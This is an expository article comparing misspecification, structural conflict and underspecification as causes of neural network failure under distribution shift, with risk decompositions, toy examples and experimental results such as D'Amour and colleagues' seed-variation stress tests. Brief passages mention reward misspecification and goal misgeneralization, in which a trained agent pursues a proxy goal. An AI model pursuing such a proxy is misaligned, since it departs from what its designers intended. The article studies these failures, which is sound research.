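# Misspecification versus underspecification as explanations of neural network failures under distribution shift

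## What do misspecification and underspecification mean?

Misspecification and underspecification are two explanations for why a neural network that does well in training fails when the data change. In misspecification, no solution the network could have learned would have worked on the new data. In underspecification, the network could have learned a solution that would have worked, but other solutions fit the training data about equally well, and training produced one of those.

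### Training, testing and distribution shift

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture is, roughly, how many units it has and how they connect. Once the architecture is fixed, each setting of the weights gives a predictor, a rule that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the name of an animal. The *hypothesis class*, written $\mathcal{F}$, is the set of all predictors that the architecture can express with some setting of its weights. For an agent that acts in an environment, the predictors are policies, which turn observations into actions.

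Training picks one member. A loss function assigns a penalty to each wrong output, and the *risk* of a predictor is its expected loss on a stated distribution of examples. On the *training distribution*, the one that the training data come from, the risk is

$$R_{\text{train}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{train}}\big[\text{loss}(f(x),y)\big].$$

Nobody can compute $R_{\text{train}}$ exactly, because it averages the loss over every example the training distribution could produce. An optimizer instead adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the available examples, which is called empirical risk minimization. A predictor could achieve a low average loss by memorizing those examples, so developers keep a random part of the data out of training and measure the loss on it at the end. The held-out examples come from the same distribution as the rest, so a low loss on them is evidence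 that $R_{\text{train}}$ is low, but not evidence about performance on any other distribution.

The *deployment distribution* is the one the finished system meets in use, and $R_{\text{dep}}(f)$ is the risk of $f$ on that distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the training and deployment distributions. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) lists quirks of data collection, drift over time and users who adapt to the system among the causes. The most basic kind is *covariate shift*, in which the frequency of inputs changes but the correct output for each input stays the same.

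Suppose an animal classifier is trained only on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that two completely different classifiers would score perfectly on this data, one that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background. The two would label a cow in the desert differently. Real systems also fail when the background changes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery and colleagues describe a recognition system that correctly labeled cows in an alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore", each with a confidence of at least 0.97, but did not return "cow".

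If the training distribution includes some cows on sand, a desert cow is *in-support*, and a large enough sample will contain a few. If it includes none, the desert cow is *out-of-support* and won't appear in a sample of any size. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that the training distribution leaves the labels arbitrary on inputs outside its support. *ExpEvolve* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which a shortcut feature correlates perfectly with the labels of a public benchmark. Two hypotheses about which feature is stable then predict the same benchmark results for every program anyone might submit, but the best program in deployment depends on which hypothesis is true.

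### Three ways to fail

Let $\tau$ be the highest deployment risk that users can accept, set above whatever floor the noise in the labels imposes. Let $\varepsilon$ be a small margin. The *near-optimal set* contains every member of the class whose training risk lies within that margin of the lowest attainable:

$$\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon = \big\{ f\in\mathcal{F} : R_{\text{train}}(f) \le \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}} R_{\text{train}}(g) + \varepsilon \big\}.$$

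(Lee and colleagues define almost the same set, but they cap the risk at a fixed value instead of at a margin above the minimum.) Suppose that training returns some $\hat f$ in $\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon$, but $\hat f$ still fails, so that $R_{\text{dep}}(\hat f) > \tau$. Then exactly one of three conditions holds.

**Misspecification.** No member of the class is good enough in deployment:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} R_{\text{dep}}(f) > \tau.$$

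An architecture that reduced each photograph to its average colour before any other processing could tell the grass pictures from the sand pictures and so pass the held-out test. But no setting of its weights would make it recognize cows regardless of the background.

**Structural conflict.** Some members of the class are good in deployment, but none of them is near-optimal in training:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} R_{\text{dep}}(f) \le \tau, \quad\text{yet}\quad R_{\text{dep}}(f) > \tau \ \text{ for every } f\in\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon.$$

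This happens when the scenery carries information that the animal alone does not. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) shows a dog that is nearly impossible to identify without its owners in view, and a spectacled bear whose facial marks are partly hidden. It also shows a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the background suggests a snow leopard. If the training set has plenty of half-hidden animals in their usual places, the predictor that does best on it must use the background, and will do badly wherever backgrounds mislead. The same problem occurs in medical imaging. Doctors draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, so the ink helps to predict cancer in the training images but stops helping on unmarked lesions.

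*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines the "ideal joint hypothesis" as the member of the class with the lowest sum of training and deployment error, where $\lambda$ denotes that sum. A large $\lambda$ means that no classifier in the class does well on both distributions. It does not distinguish structural conflict from misspecification, since $\lambda$ is also large when no classifier in the class does well in deployment at all. A small $\lambda$ is more informative, because it means that some classifier in the class does well on both distributions and the failure lies in not having found it.

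**Underspecification.** The near-optimal set contains a predictor that works in deployment, and training returned a different one:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon} R_{\text{dep}}(f) \le \tau < R_{\text{dep}}(\hat f).$$

The cows and camels are a pure case of underspecification, provided that every animal is in plain view. Which near-optimal predictor training returns depends on the *inductive bias*, the preference for some predictors over others that comes from the architecture, the initial weights or the optimizer. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that some such bias is unavoidable, since data alone rarely constrain a model enough. Held-out testing cannot reveal which predictor training returned. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that this matters for safety, because two networks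 can perform equally on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways and generalize differently, so standard evaluation gives too little assurance about widely deployed systems. Detecting the difference takes a *stress test*, an evaluation on inputs chosen to expose behaviour that a held-out sample does not test, such as photos of cows on beaches.

For agents, the ambiguity can be about goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) models a shift in which few training levels distinguish the true goal from a proxy, but a larger share of deployment levels do.

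Whether a case counts as structural conflict or underspecification depends on the margin $\varepsilon$. Suppose the background-reader classifies 99.5% of photographs from the training distribution correctly and the animal-reader 99.2%. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, only the background-reader is near-optimal and the case is a structural conflict, but with a margin of one point, both are near-optimal and the case is underspecification. No single margin is uniquely right, though a sensible one would match the differences in accuracy that the training procedure and the held-out test can reliably resolve.

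### Where the words come from

*Misspecification* is a term from statistics, where a model is a family of probability distributions. Cosma Shalizi's *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) defines a model as well-specified if the distribution that generated the data belongs to the family, and mis-specified if it does not. Peter Huber studied maximum likelihood under "nonstandard conditions" in 1967, and Halbert White published "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models" in Econometrica in 1982. In *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, a review of White's later book, Shalizi explains that an estimate from a misspecified model can at best converge to the best approximation in the family.

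Learning theorists call the well-specified case *realizable*, meaning that the true target function lies in the hypothesis class. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie dropped that assumption in *Toward efficient agnostic learning* (1992), and chose the word "agnostic" because the algorithm's designer no longer assumes that nature has a simple explanation. An agnostic learner can have only a *best-in-class guarantee*, which means that it does nearly as well as the best function in the class, whether or not that function is the true one.

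Game theorists use a condition related to realizability, called the *grain of truth*. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer consider two players in an infinitely repeated game, each of whom best-responds to private beliefs about the other. If each assigns positive probability to the other's actual strategy, both eventually predict the play accurately and settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing strategy alone. Realizability applies the same requirement to the whole environment, so a Bayesian agent's prior must assign positive probability to the true environment.

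Shalizi thinks that very few models of anything are well-specified. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge et al., 2023) treats the assumption as realistic for modern machine learning, arguing that large models are so expressive that every possible true distribution "almost" falls in the class. These positions are compatible, since Shalizi's concerns exact truth and the paper's concerns close approximation. Under covariate shift, the true function is right on every input, so it has the lowest risk on both the training and deployment distributions. If the class contains the true function exactly, misspecification and structural conflict are both impossible. If it doesn't, the best predictor in training may differ from the best one in deployment, which is why *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023)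 calls covariate shift a serious problem for misspecified models.

A class that almost contains the truth can still lead to large errors in deployment. Suppose it contains a predictor within 0.1 of the truth on every input, so its squared error is at most 0.01 on any distribution. Amortila and colleagues proved that empirical risk minimization can choose another predictor with about the same training risk, whose errors all fall on inputs that are much more common in deployment. If those inputs are 25 times as common there, the chosen predictor's squared error can come arbitrarily close to 0.25, even with unlimited training data. A statistician would call that class misspecified, but by the risk conditions above the failure is underspecification for any tolerance between 0.01 and 0.25, because the class contained a good predictor that fit the training distribution about as well and was not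 chosen.

*Underspecification* in the present sense is much younger. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) introduced this sense in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, whose first version dates from November 2020. They call a pipeline (the full procedure for training and validating a predictor) underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. They distinguish this from failures due to "structural mismatch between training and deployment domains", which include the ink marks example, and support the distinction with experiments in several fields. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe underspecification less technically as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

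One of the paper's examples, which involves no neural network, shows that a model can be entirely true and still underspecified. The textbook model of an epidemic has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the case counts from this period determine only that difference. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ per day and $D = 10$ days and one with $\beta = 0.7$ per day and $D = 2$ days both start out growing at a rate of 0.2 per day, but the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%.

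*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) makes a similar distinction for networks trained on simulated data. It distinguishes model misspecification, where the simulator's distribution differs from the real one, from gaps that limited simulation leaves even when the model is correct.

### Two other uses of the words

In AI safety, "misspecification" often refers to a reward function that rewards an agent for something other than what the designer wanted. The fault is in the training signal, regardless of what the hypothesis class contains. If it resembles any of the three failures, it resembles structural conflict, because the policy that scores best in training is a bad one to deploy. An underspecified reward, by contrast, can be correct on every training example. "Misspecification" can also refer to mistaken models of people, as in the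 title of Anca Dragan's talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*.

In everyday use, "underspecified" also describes a vague instruction to a chatbot, such as "make this shorter", which leaves open what to cut. The missing information concerns only that request, and the chatbot can ask for it. In the cow and camel case, the information was missing during training, and the trained classifier's outputs may not show that anything was left open.

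### Why the answer matters

Theorists of rational agents have studied what goes wrong when the true environment is not among an agent's hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) notes that this undoes a number of theoretical guarantees. This theory assumes misspecification, so if networks mostly fail through underspecification, it may describe a problem they mostly do not have. Fixing misspecification takes a richer class of predictors, and even a million labels would not help the classifier that sees only average colour. A richer class does not fix underspecification, because it does not break the tie among predictors that already fit and may well add more of them. Breaking the tie takes a better inductive bias or more informative data, though one labelled photograph of a cow in the desert could be enough. Lee and colleagues studied tasks where a spurious feature predicted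 the training labels perfectly. They trained a network to produce several disagreeing predictors, then chose among them using four labels from the deployment distribution, and this beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

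## Where does underspecification fit among the standard sources of error?

Learning theory has a standard account of why a trained predictor falls short of the best possible one, and underspecification isn't in it. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, gave the account its three-part form by comparing four predictors on a single distribution. Let $f^*$ be the function with the lowest risk of all, whether or not the network can express it, and let $f_{\mathcal F}$ be the best member of the hypothesis class. Let $f_n$ be the member with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples, and $\tilde f_n$ whatever the optimizer had reached when it stopped. Then

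$$R(\tilde f_n) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal F}) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde f_n) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimization error}}$$

Approximation error comes from the limits of the class, estimation error from having finitely many examples, and optimization error from stopping before the exact minimum. Bottou and Bousquet average each term over random draws of the training set. A larger class lowers approximation error but tends to raise estimation error, which more examples reduce. When computing time is the bottleneck, a crude optimizer can reach a lower total error than an accurate one. Bottou and Bousquet showed this for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each random example and so processes more examples in the time available.

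All three errors can be zero on the training distribution while the deployment risk is as high as it can be. The classifier that tells cows from camels by the background labels every training photograph correctly, so no function does better and all three errors are zero. If every deployment photograph shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the classifier is wrong every time. Bottou and Bousquet set this possibility aside by assuming, for simplicity, that $f^*$, $f_{\mathcal F}$ and $f_n$ are unique. Without that assumption, many predictors can tie for best in the class, and the decomposition assigns them all the same errors.

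A recent restatement handles the problem differently. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, let $R$ average over the situations a system meets after deployment, and treat the training data as a finite and often biased approximation to them. The cow classifier's failure then counts as estimation error, and Maier and colleagues blame finite sampling for underspecification. That seems to merge two problems with different remedies. Sampling noise shrinks as examples accumulate, but a million more photographs of cows on grass would do nothing to separate the animal-reader from the background-reader. (They also label the optimization error non-negative, which isn't guaranteed: an optimizer that stops early sometimes lands on a predictor with lower risk than the exact minimizer of the training loss.)

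### Splitting the deployment risk

To locate underspecification, the comparison has to take place in deployment. Let $R^*_{\text{dep}}$ be the lowest deployment risk that any function at all could achieve, and suppose that training went well, so that the returned predictor $\hat f$ lies in the near-optimal set $\mathcal F_\varepsilon$. Then

$$R_{\text{dep}}(\hat f) - R^*_{\text{dep}} = \underbrace{\min_{\mathcal F} R_{\text{dep}} - R^*_{\text{dep}}}_{\text{misspecification}} + \underbrace{\min_{\mathcal F_\varepsilon} R_{\text{dep}} - \min_{\mathcal F} R_{\text{dep}}}_{\text{structural conflict}} + \underbrace{R_{\text{dep}}(\hat f) - \min_{\mathcal F_\varepsilon} R_{\text{dep}}}_{\text{underspecification}}$$

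This is an identity that holds for any loss, network and shift, because two quantities are each added once and subtracted once. None of the terms can be negative, because $\hat f$ is in $\mathcal F_\varepsilon$, $\mathcal F_\varepsilon$ is a subset of $\mathcal F$, and a minimum over a subset is never lower than the minimum over the full set.

Estimation and optimization error together equal the gap between $R_{\text{train}}(\hat f)$ and the lowest training risk in the class, so $\mathcal F_\varepsilon$ is the set of predictors for which the two add up to at most $\varepsilon$. If they add up to more, training went badly, and a large enough held-out test will detect it. Approximation error on the training distribution does not appear, but the misspecification term is its counterpart in deployment. The two can differ greatly. For example, the classifier that sees only average colour has no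 approximation error on the training photographs but a great deal on the deployment photographs.

We add the terms to $R^*_{\text{dep}}$ from left to right and name the failure after the term that brings the total above the tolerance $\tau$. A failure classified as underspecification can therefore still include some misspecification. Widening the margin $\varepsilon$ can move risk from the structural-conflict term to the underspecification term, but it doesn't change the total.

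The closest published match is in transfer learning, where data from one distribution help with prediction on another. In *Help Me Help You*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024) measure excess risk relative to the best member of the class, which excludes error from misspecification, and they let the margin shrink to zero. Their "lower pivot" and "upper pivot" are, roughly, the smallest and largest excess deployment risk among the predictors that are optimal in training. The lower pivot is the structural-conflict term, and the difference between the pivots is the most underspecification that flawless training could produce. For a margin above zero, they call the largest excess deployment risk in the near-optimal set the "weak modulus of transfer". They show that many published measures of how similar two distributions are amount to upper bounds on this modulus.

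One of those measures comes from Ben-David and colleagues. For a classifier $f$, and leaving out a term for sampling error, their theorem states that

$$R_{\text{dep}}(f) \le R_{\text{train}}(f) + \tfrac12 d + \lambda$$

Here $\tfrac12 d$ is the largest change between training and deployment in how often any two classifiers in the class disagree, and $\lambda$ is, as before, the summed error of the ideal joint hypothesis. That hypothesis belongs to the near-optimal set as long as $\varepsilon$ is at least $\lambda$, so misspecification and structural conflict together add at most $\lambda$. Underspecification has to enter through $d$. With the backgrounds swapped, $\lambda$ is zero, but the animal-reader and the background-reader never disagree in training and always disagree in deployment, so $\tfrac12 d$ is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%. This is the background-reader's actual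 error, but the bound is useless for the animal-reader, whose error is zero. The bound is the same for both because it depends on $f$ only through its training error. Its practical advantage is that $d$ can be estimated from unlabelled photographs, although estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from deployment.

### A line fitted to a curve

Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$ with no noise, the hypothesis class contains only straight lines, and the loss is squared error. Training inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and deployment inputs uniform on $[1,2]$. With unlimited data, training returns the line $x - \tfrac16$, whose training error is

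$$\int_0^1 \left(x^2 - x + \tfrac16\right)^2 dx = \tfrac1{180} \approx 0.006$$

The same integral from 1 to 2 gives a deployment error of $\tfrac{241}{180}$, or about 1.34. A different line, $3x - \tfrac{13}{6}$, has a deployment error of only $\tfrac1{180}$ but a training error of $\tfrac{241}{180}$.

The misspecification term is only $\tfrac1{180}$, even though a statistician would readily call this misspecification because no line is a parabola. At zero margin the near-optimal set contains a single line, so the underspecification term is zero and the remaining $\tfrac{240}{180} = \tfrac43$ is structural conflict. Unless users need an error below 0.006, the main problem is that the line that does well in deployment fits the training data very badly. Even a margin of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ admits slightly steeper lines, the best of which has a deployment error of about 1.09, so about 0.25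 moves from the structural conflict term to the underspecification term.

A richer class does not always help. If it contains all quadratics, perfect data on $[0,1]$ determine the parabola everywhere, and all three terms are zero. A very flexible network comes close to containing all continuous functions. That larger class includes the function that follows $x^2$ up to $x = 1$ and then stays flat, which fits the training data perfectly but has a deployment error of 2.53, almost twice that of the trained line. In that case, enlarging the class replaces a structural conflict with underspecification.

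### Two features that agree in training

Now let each input have two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let $y = x_1$. In training the features are always equal, and in deployment they always have opposite signs, so $x_2 = -x_1$. The class contains every predictor of the form $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In training this simplifies to $(w_1 + w_2)x_1$, and every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits perfectly. In deployment it becomes $(w_1 - w_2)x_1$. Substituting $w_1 = 1 - w_2$ gives the deployment error of any perfect fit:

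$$\mathbb E_{\text{dep}}\big[(w_1 - w_2 - 1)^2 x_1^2\big] = 4w_2^2\,\mathbb E_{\text{dep}}[x_1^2]$$

The weights $(1, 0)$ have no error in either setting, so misspecification and structural conflict are both zero and the whole error is underspecification. This error can be arbitrarily large. For example, the weights $(-9, 10)$ fit the training data as well as any others, but their deployment error is 400 times the mean square of $x_1$. Gradient descent starting from zero gives both weights identical updates and ends at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which predicts zero for every deployment input.

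Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, but near-copies can cause similar errors. Javidian (2026), in *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation*, simulated a target with a few true causes and many noisy proxies that followed the causes in training but reversed sign in deployment. A method that compressed all the inputs into a small summary relied on the proxies and had a root-mean-square error of 10.03 in deployment. The same kind of method had an error of 1.02 when restricted to the true causes, but that restriction requires knowing the causal structure in advance.

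A few labels from deployment can substitute for that knowledge, though how much they help depends on the class of predictors. Hanneke and Kpotufe vary the two-feature problem so that a predictor may multiply either feature by a number $c$ but can't mix them. Their features are again equal in training but independent in deployment. Relying on the wrong feature with $c = 1$ has an excess error of 0 in training and 2 in deployment. A handful of deployment labels is enough to rule out the wrong feature, and the plentiful training data can then determine $c$ precisely. Neither data set could do as well alone. Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove that combining the data sets can't give this advantage when the loss is convex and every blend of two predictors in the class is also in the class, as with the unrestricted weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Blends of the right and wrong predictors fit the training data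 too, and a few noisy labels can't rule them all out. This may partly explain why four labels helped so much for Lee and colleagues, whose method first reduced the candidates to a few that disagreed.

### Random features

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* analyses a model closer to a typical neural network than either toy problem is. The model has one hidden layer, its first-layer weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second layer. The target is a linear function of the inputs. Once the network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, many settings of the second layer fit the examples exactly. The paper analyses the setting with the smallest weights, which is the one gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero.

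In the limit where the input dimension, the number of hidden units and the number of examples grow in fixed proportion, two networks with independently drawn first layers have indistinguishable risk on the training distribution. Yet they are about as different as two functions with that risk can be. The difference shows when the same small vector, chosen to hurt one of the networks, is added to every test input. That network's risk roughly triples, while the risk of an independently drawn network hardly changes. Simulations with 80-dimensional inputs, averaged over 50 runs, match the theory.

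If structural conflict were the only cause, we would expect similar damage to both networks. Still, the shift is adversarial, since constructing the vector requires knowing the targeted network's random weights. The result establishes that every such network has its own weak direction, but not that real-world shifts tend to occur in that direction.

### What coverage guarantees

In both toy problems, training covers essentially none of the deployment inputs. With some coverage, covariate shift has a simple guarantee, which Amortila and colleagues describe as a classical density-ratio argument. Let $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{dep}}$ be the densities of inputs in training and deployment, and let $C$ be the largest value of $p_{\text{dep}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. Suppose the class contains a pointwise optimum $f^\circ$, a predictor whose expected loss is as low as possible at every single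 input. For another predictor $f$, let $e(x)$ be its expected loss at $x$ minus that of $f^\circ$. Then $e(x)$ is never negative, and

$$R_{\text{dep}}(f) - R_{\text{dep}}(f^\circ) = \int e(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\,dx \;\le\; C\int e(x)\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\,dx = C\,\big[R_{\text{train}}(f) - R_{\text{train}}(f^\circ)\big]$$

Under these assumptions misspecification and structural conflict are both zero, and underspecification is at most $C\varepsilon$. This bound is weak when $C$ is large. Suppose that one in a thousand training photographs and half of the deployment photographs show a cow in the desert, and that the rest show ordinary scenes. Then $C$ is 500. A classifier that gets only the desert cows wrong has an excess error of 0.001 in training and 0.5 in deployment, which is exactly the bound. In a held-out test of 1,000 photographs, it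 would make about one mistake, which few developers would worry about.

But coverage does turn a tie into a near-tie, which enough data can break. To keep the excess deployment error under 0.01, training has to get within 0.00002 of the optimum. Amortila and colleagues describe the effect in terms of data, saying that the mismatch divides the effective number of examples by $C$. In the two-feature problem, a small share $p$ of training examples with opposite signs would be enough to make $(1, 0)$ the unique optimum. A predictor whose weights sum to 1 would then have a deployment error exactly $1/p$ times its training error, if $x_1$ has the same distribution in both settings.

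### When reweighting helps

The bound depends on $e(x)$ never being negative, and under misspecification that can fail. In the parabola example, if a tenth of the training inputs are instead spread evenly over $[1,2]$ and the rest over $[0,1]$, while deployment is still uniform on $[1,2]$, then $C$ is 10. The best line for the new training distribution is about $1.62x - 0.44$. Its excess training risk is zero by definition, so the bound would make its excess deployment risk zero too. But its deployment error is 0.285, when another line could have achieved 0.006. No line is best at every input, and in the training average the trained line's smaller errors on the common inputs offset its larger errors on the rare ones. The ratio can still bound the total risk, because the deployment error is at most ten times the training error when both include the part that no line can remove. Amortila and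 colleagues call the growth of that part misspecification amplification.

Importance weighting, the standard correction, multiplies the loss on each training example by $w(x) = p_{\text{dep}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, which makes the weighted training loss an unbiased estimate of the deployment risk. In the parabola problem, the weights are 0 below $x = 1$ and 10 above it, and with enough data the weighted fit is $3x - \tfrac{13}{6}$, the best line for deployment. This removes the structural conflict but leaves the misspecification error of $\tfrac1{180}$. The method ignores nine tenths of the training data here, and it requires knowing or estimating the density ratio $w(x)$.

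Shimodaira worked out when importance weighting is worthwhile in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) summarize the result in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, using the same kind of example, a quadratic true function and a class of linear functions. If the class excludes the true function, the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, which can differ drastically from the best one for deployment. If the class contains the true function, weighting is unnecessary because that function is optimal on both distributions. Gogolashvili and colleagues also extend the result to kernel methods, which include very flexible classes. Even with these classes, weighting may be needed if, for example, the true function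 is less smooth than any function in the class.

For realizable problems, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* goes further and proves that no method without deployment labels beats the plain unweighted fit by more than a constant factor. This doesn't guarantee that a large enough network can ignore covariate shift, because the theorem assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, and its error bound depends on the inverse of a matrix that measures how much information the training inputs give about each parameter. In the two-feature problem, the inputs give no information about $w_1 - w_2$, so the matrix has no inverse and the bound doesn't apply, even though the model class contains the true model.

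Importance weighting doesn't help there either, because two predictors with zero loss on every training example still have zero loss after any reweighting. Deep networks seem to behave somewhat like this in practice. Gogolashvili and colleagues recount an experiment by Byrd and Lipton (2019) in which weighting affected a deep classifier early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the two classes.

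### Inputs that training never covers

If deployment includes inputs outside the support of the training distribution, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee is empty. Even infinite data would reveal only the training distribution, so determining the correct output at such inputs takes a further assumption. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the usual assumptions into formulas that hold everywhere, general properties such as periodicity, and known mechanisms such as physical laws. Checking each feature separately can miss such inputs. If $x_1$ in the two-feature example is symmetric around zero, then $x_2$ has the same distribution in training and deployment, and only the combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are new.

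Pfister and Bühlmann propose a fairly mild assumption, that the function's derivatives of some chosen order are no more extreme outside the support than inside it. For the parabola, the result depends heavily on which order is chosen. On $[0,1]$ the slope of $x^2$ runs from 0 to 2. If the slope stays in that range, the value at $x = 2$ must lie between 1 and 3, but the true value is 4. If the assumption concerns the second derivative, which equals 2 everywhere, the value must be exactly 4. Data from $[0,1]$ are equally consistent with both versions of the assumption, so they give no basis for choosing between them.

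Neural networks make some such assumption implicitly, and it can vary from one training run to the next. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) describes models trained on inputs that took only the values 0 and 1. All of them predicted well at those two values but behaved differently in between, and their predictions depended more on the random seed when the training data had no noise. The paper adds that a network's architecture can extend the support beyond what the data provide. For example, a translation-invariant network will treat a shifted input predictably even if no training input was in that position.

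## How can one tell which of the two caused a failure?

To help explain a failure in deployment, a developer can retrain the network with a different random seed, fit the same architecture to deployment data, write down weights that solve the task, or switch to a larger architecture. Each experiment alone can only partly distinguish between misspecification, structural conflict and underspecification.

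### Retraining with a new seed

The random seed determines the random parts of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing it doesn't alter the architecture or the training distribution, so the set of near-optimal predictors stays the same. If two runs score equally well on held-out data but differently in deployment, that set must contain predictors that behave differently. If the failure came purely from a structural conflict, we would expect both networks to have the same defects.

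*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* turns this reasoning into a protocol. D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of a network, varying only the seed or another small detail, and confirmed that held-out performance hardly changed. Then they ran stress tests and looked at how much the results varied. Where they had enough networks, they also checked whether held-out performance predicted the stress test results, since a strong correlation would mean they had set too loose a threshold for near-optimal performance. Finally, they looked for evidence that the differences were systematic rather than sampling noise.

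| Task | Networks | Held-out performance | Performance under stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.9% correct (s.d. 0.1) | Pixelated: 19.7% (s.d. 2.4); ObjectNet: 25.9% (s.d. 0.2) |
| Photographs, BiT | 30 | 86.2% correct (s.d. 0.1) | Altered contrast: 46.2% (s.d. 1.9); ObjectNet: 52.0% (s.d. 0.5) |
| Retinal scans | 10 | Similar across networks | Wider spread on a camera type absent from training |
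| Skin conditions | 10 | Similar across networks | Wider spread on some skin types |
| Sentence similarity | 100 | 0.87 to 0.90 correlation with human scores | 0.3 to 0.7 correlation with occupational gender statistics |
| Pronoun resolution | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | 0.26 to 0.51 correlation with the same statistics |
| Kidney injury from health records | 15 | 34.6 to 36.6 on a precision-recall score | Lower and more widely spread |

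"S.d." is the standard deviation across networks, in percentage points. Both vision networks were trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, but BiT is larger and was first trained on another 300 million images. ObjectNet shows familiar kinds of object in unfamiliar settings. The spread on ObjectNet was small but, unlike the spread on the ordinary test images, larger than random errors would produce (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50). Two ResNet-50s disagreed on about 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

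The medical imaging evidence is stronger for the retinal networks than for the skin networks. The retinal networks' extra spread on the new camera type was hard to attribute to the smaller test sample (p = 0.007). For the skin networks, sampling noise could explain the spread on three of the four skin types tested, and the p-value for the fourth was 0.03.

The language results are stronger. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task. One stress test measured how much more similar a network rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". In some networks, this difference closely followed the share of women in each occupation, and in others only weakly. Networks with a strong gender association were barely more accurate on the held-out test, with a rank correlation of 0.21 for the sentence similarity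 task and 0.08 for the pronoun task. This is evidence against a structural conflict, because a network could evidently do the task well without relying much on the stereotype. In a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, held-out accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4% and had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy on HANS, a stress test in which shared words no longer indicate the answer.

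The health-records networks predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using data from 703,782 patients. The researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Both the timing and the choice of tests partly reflect hospital routine, which can differ elsewhere. These changes flipped some of the networks' decisions, and when two networks differed only in their random seeds, most of the flipped decisions were for different patients or times in one network than in the other.

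When networks trained from different seeds differ in deployment risk, the worst network's underspecification term is at least the gap between its risk and that of the best network found. That gap may still be a small part of the failure. On pixelated photographs, the average ResNet-50 lost 56 percentage points of accuracy, while the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4 points. Nearly all of the loss was common to the 50 networks, and comparing seeds can't show whether the architecture, the training data or a shared inductive bias caused it. A spread across seeds also doesn't prove that the near-optimal set contains a predictor that works, since every network in the sample may be bad.

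### Does training accuracy predict deployment accuracy?

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported a pattern that seems to limit how much underspecification can explain. They trained over 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. When the axes were rescaled to stretch the regions near 0% and 100%, the points often fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, and tested on a re-collected version of it, the line accounted for 99.5% of the variation (an $R^2$ of 0.995). For 162 models of satellite images tested on later years, $R^2$ was 0.984. Nearest-neighbour methods and modern networks lay on the same line, and training for longer or on more data only moved models along it. If accuracy in deployment were exactly a function of accuracy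 on the training distribution, the choice among near-optimal predictors would make little difference to average accuracy in deployment.

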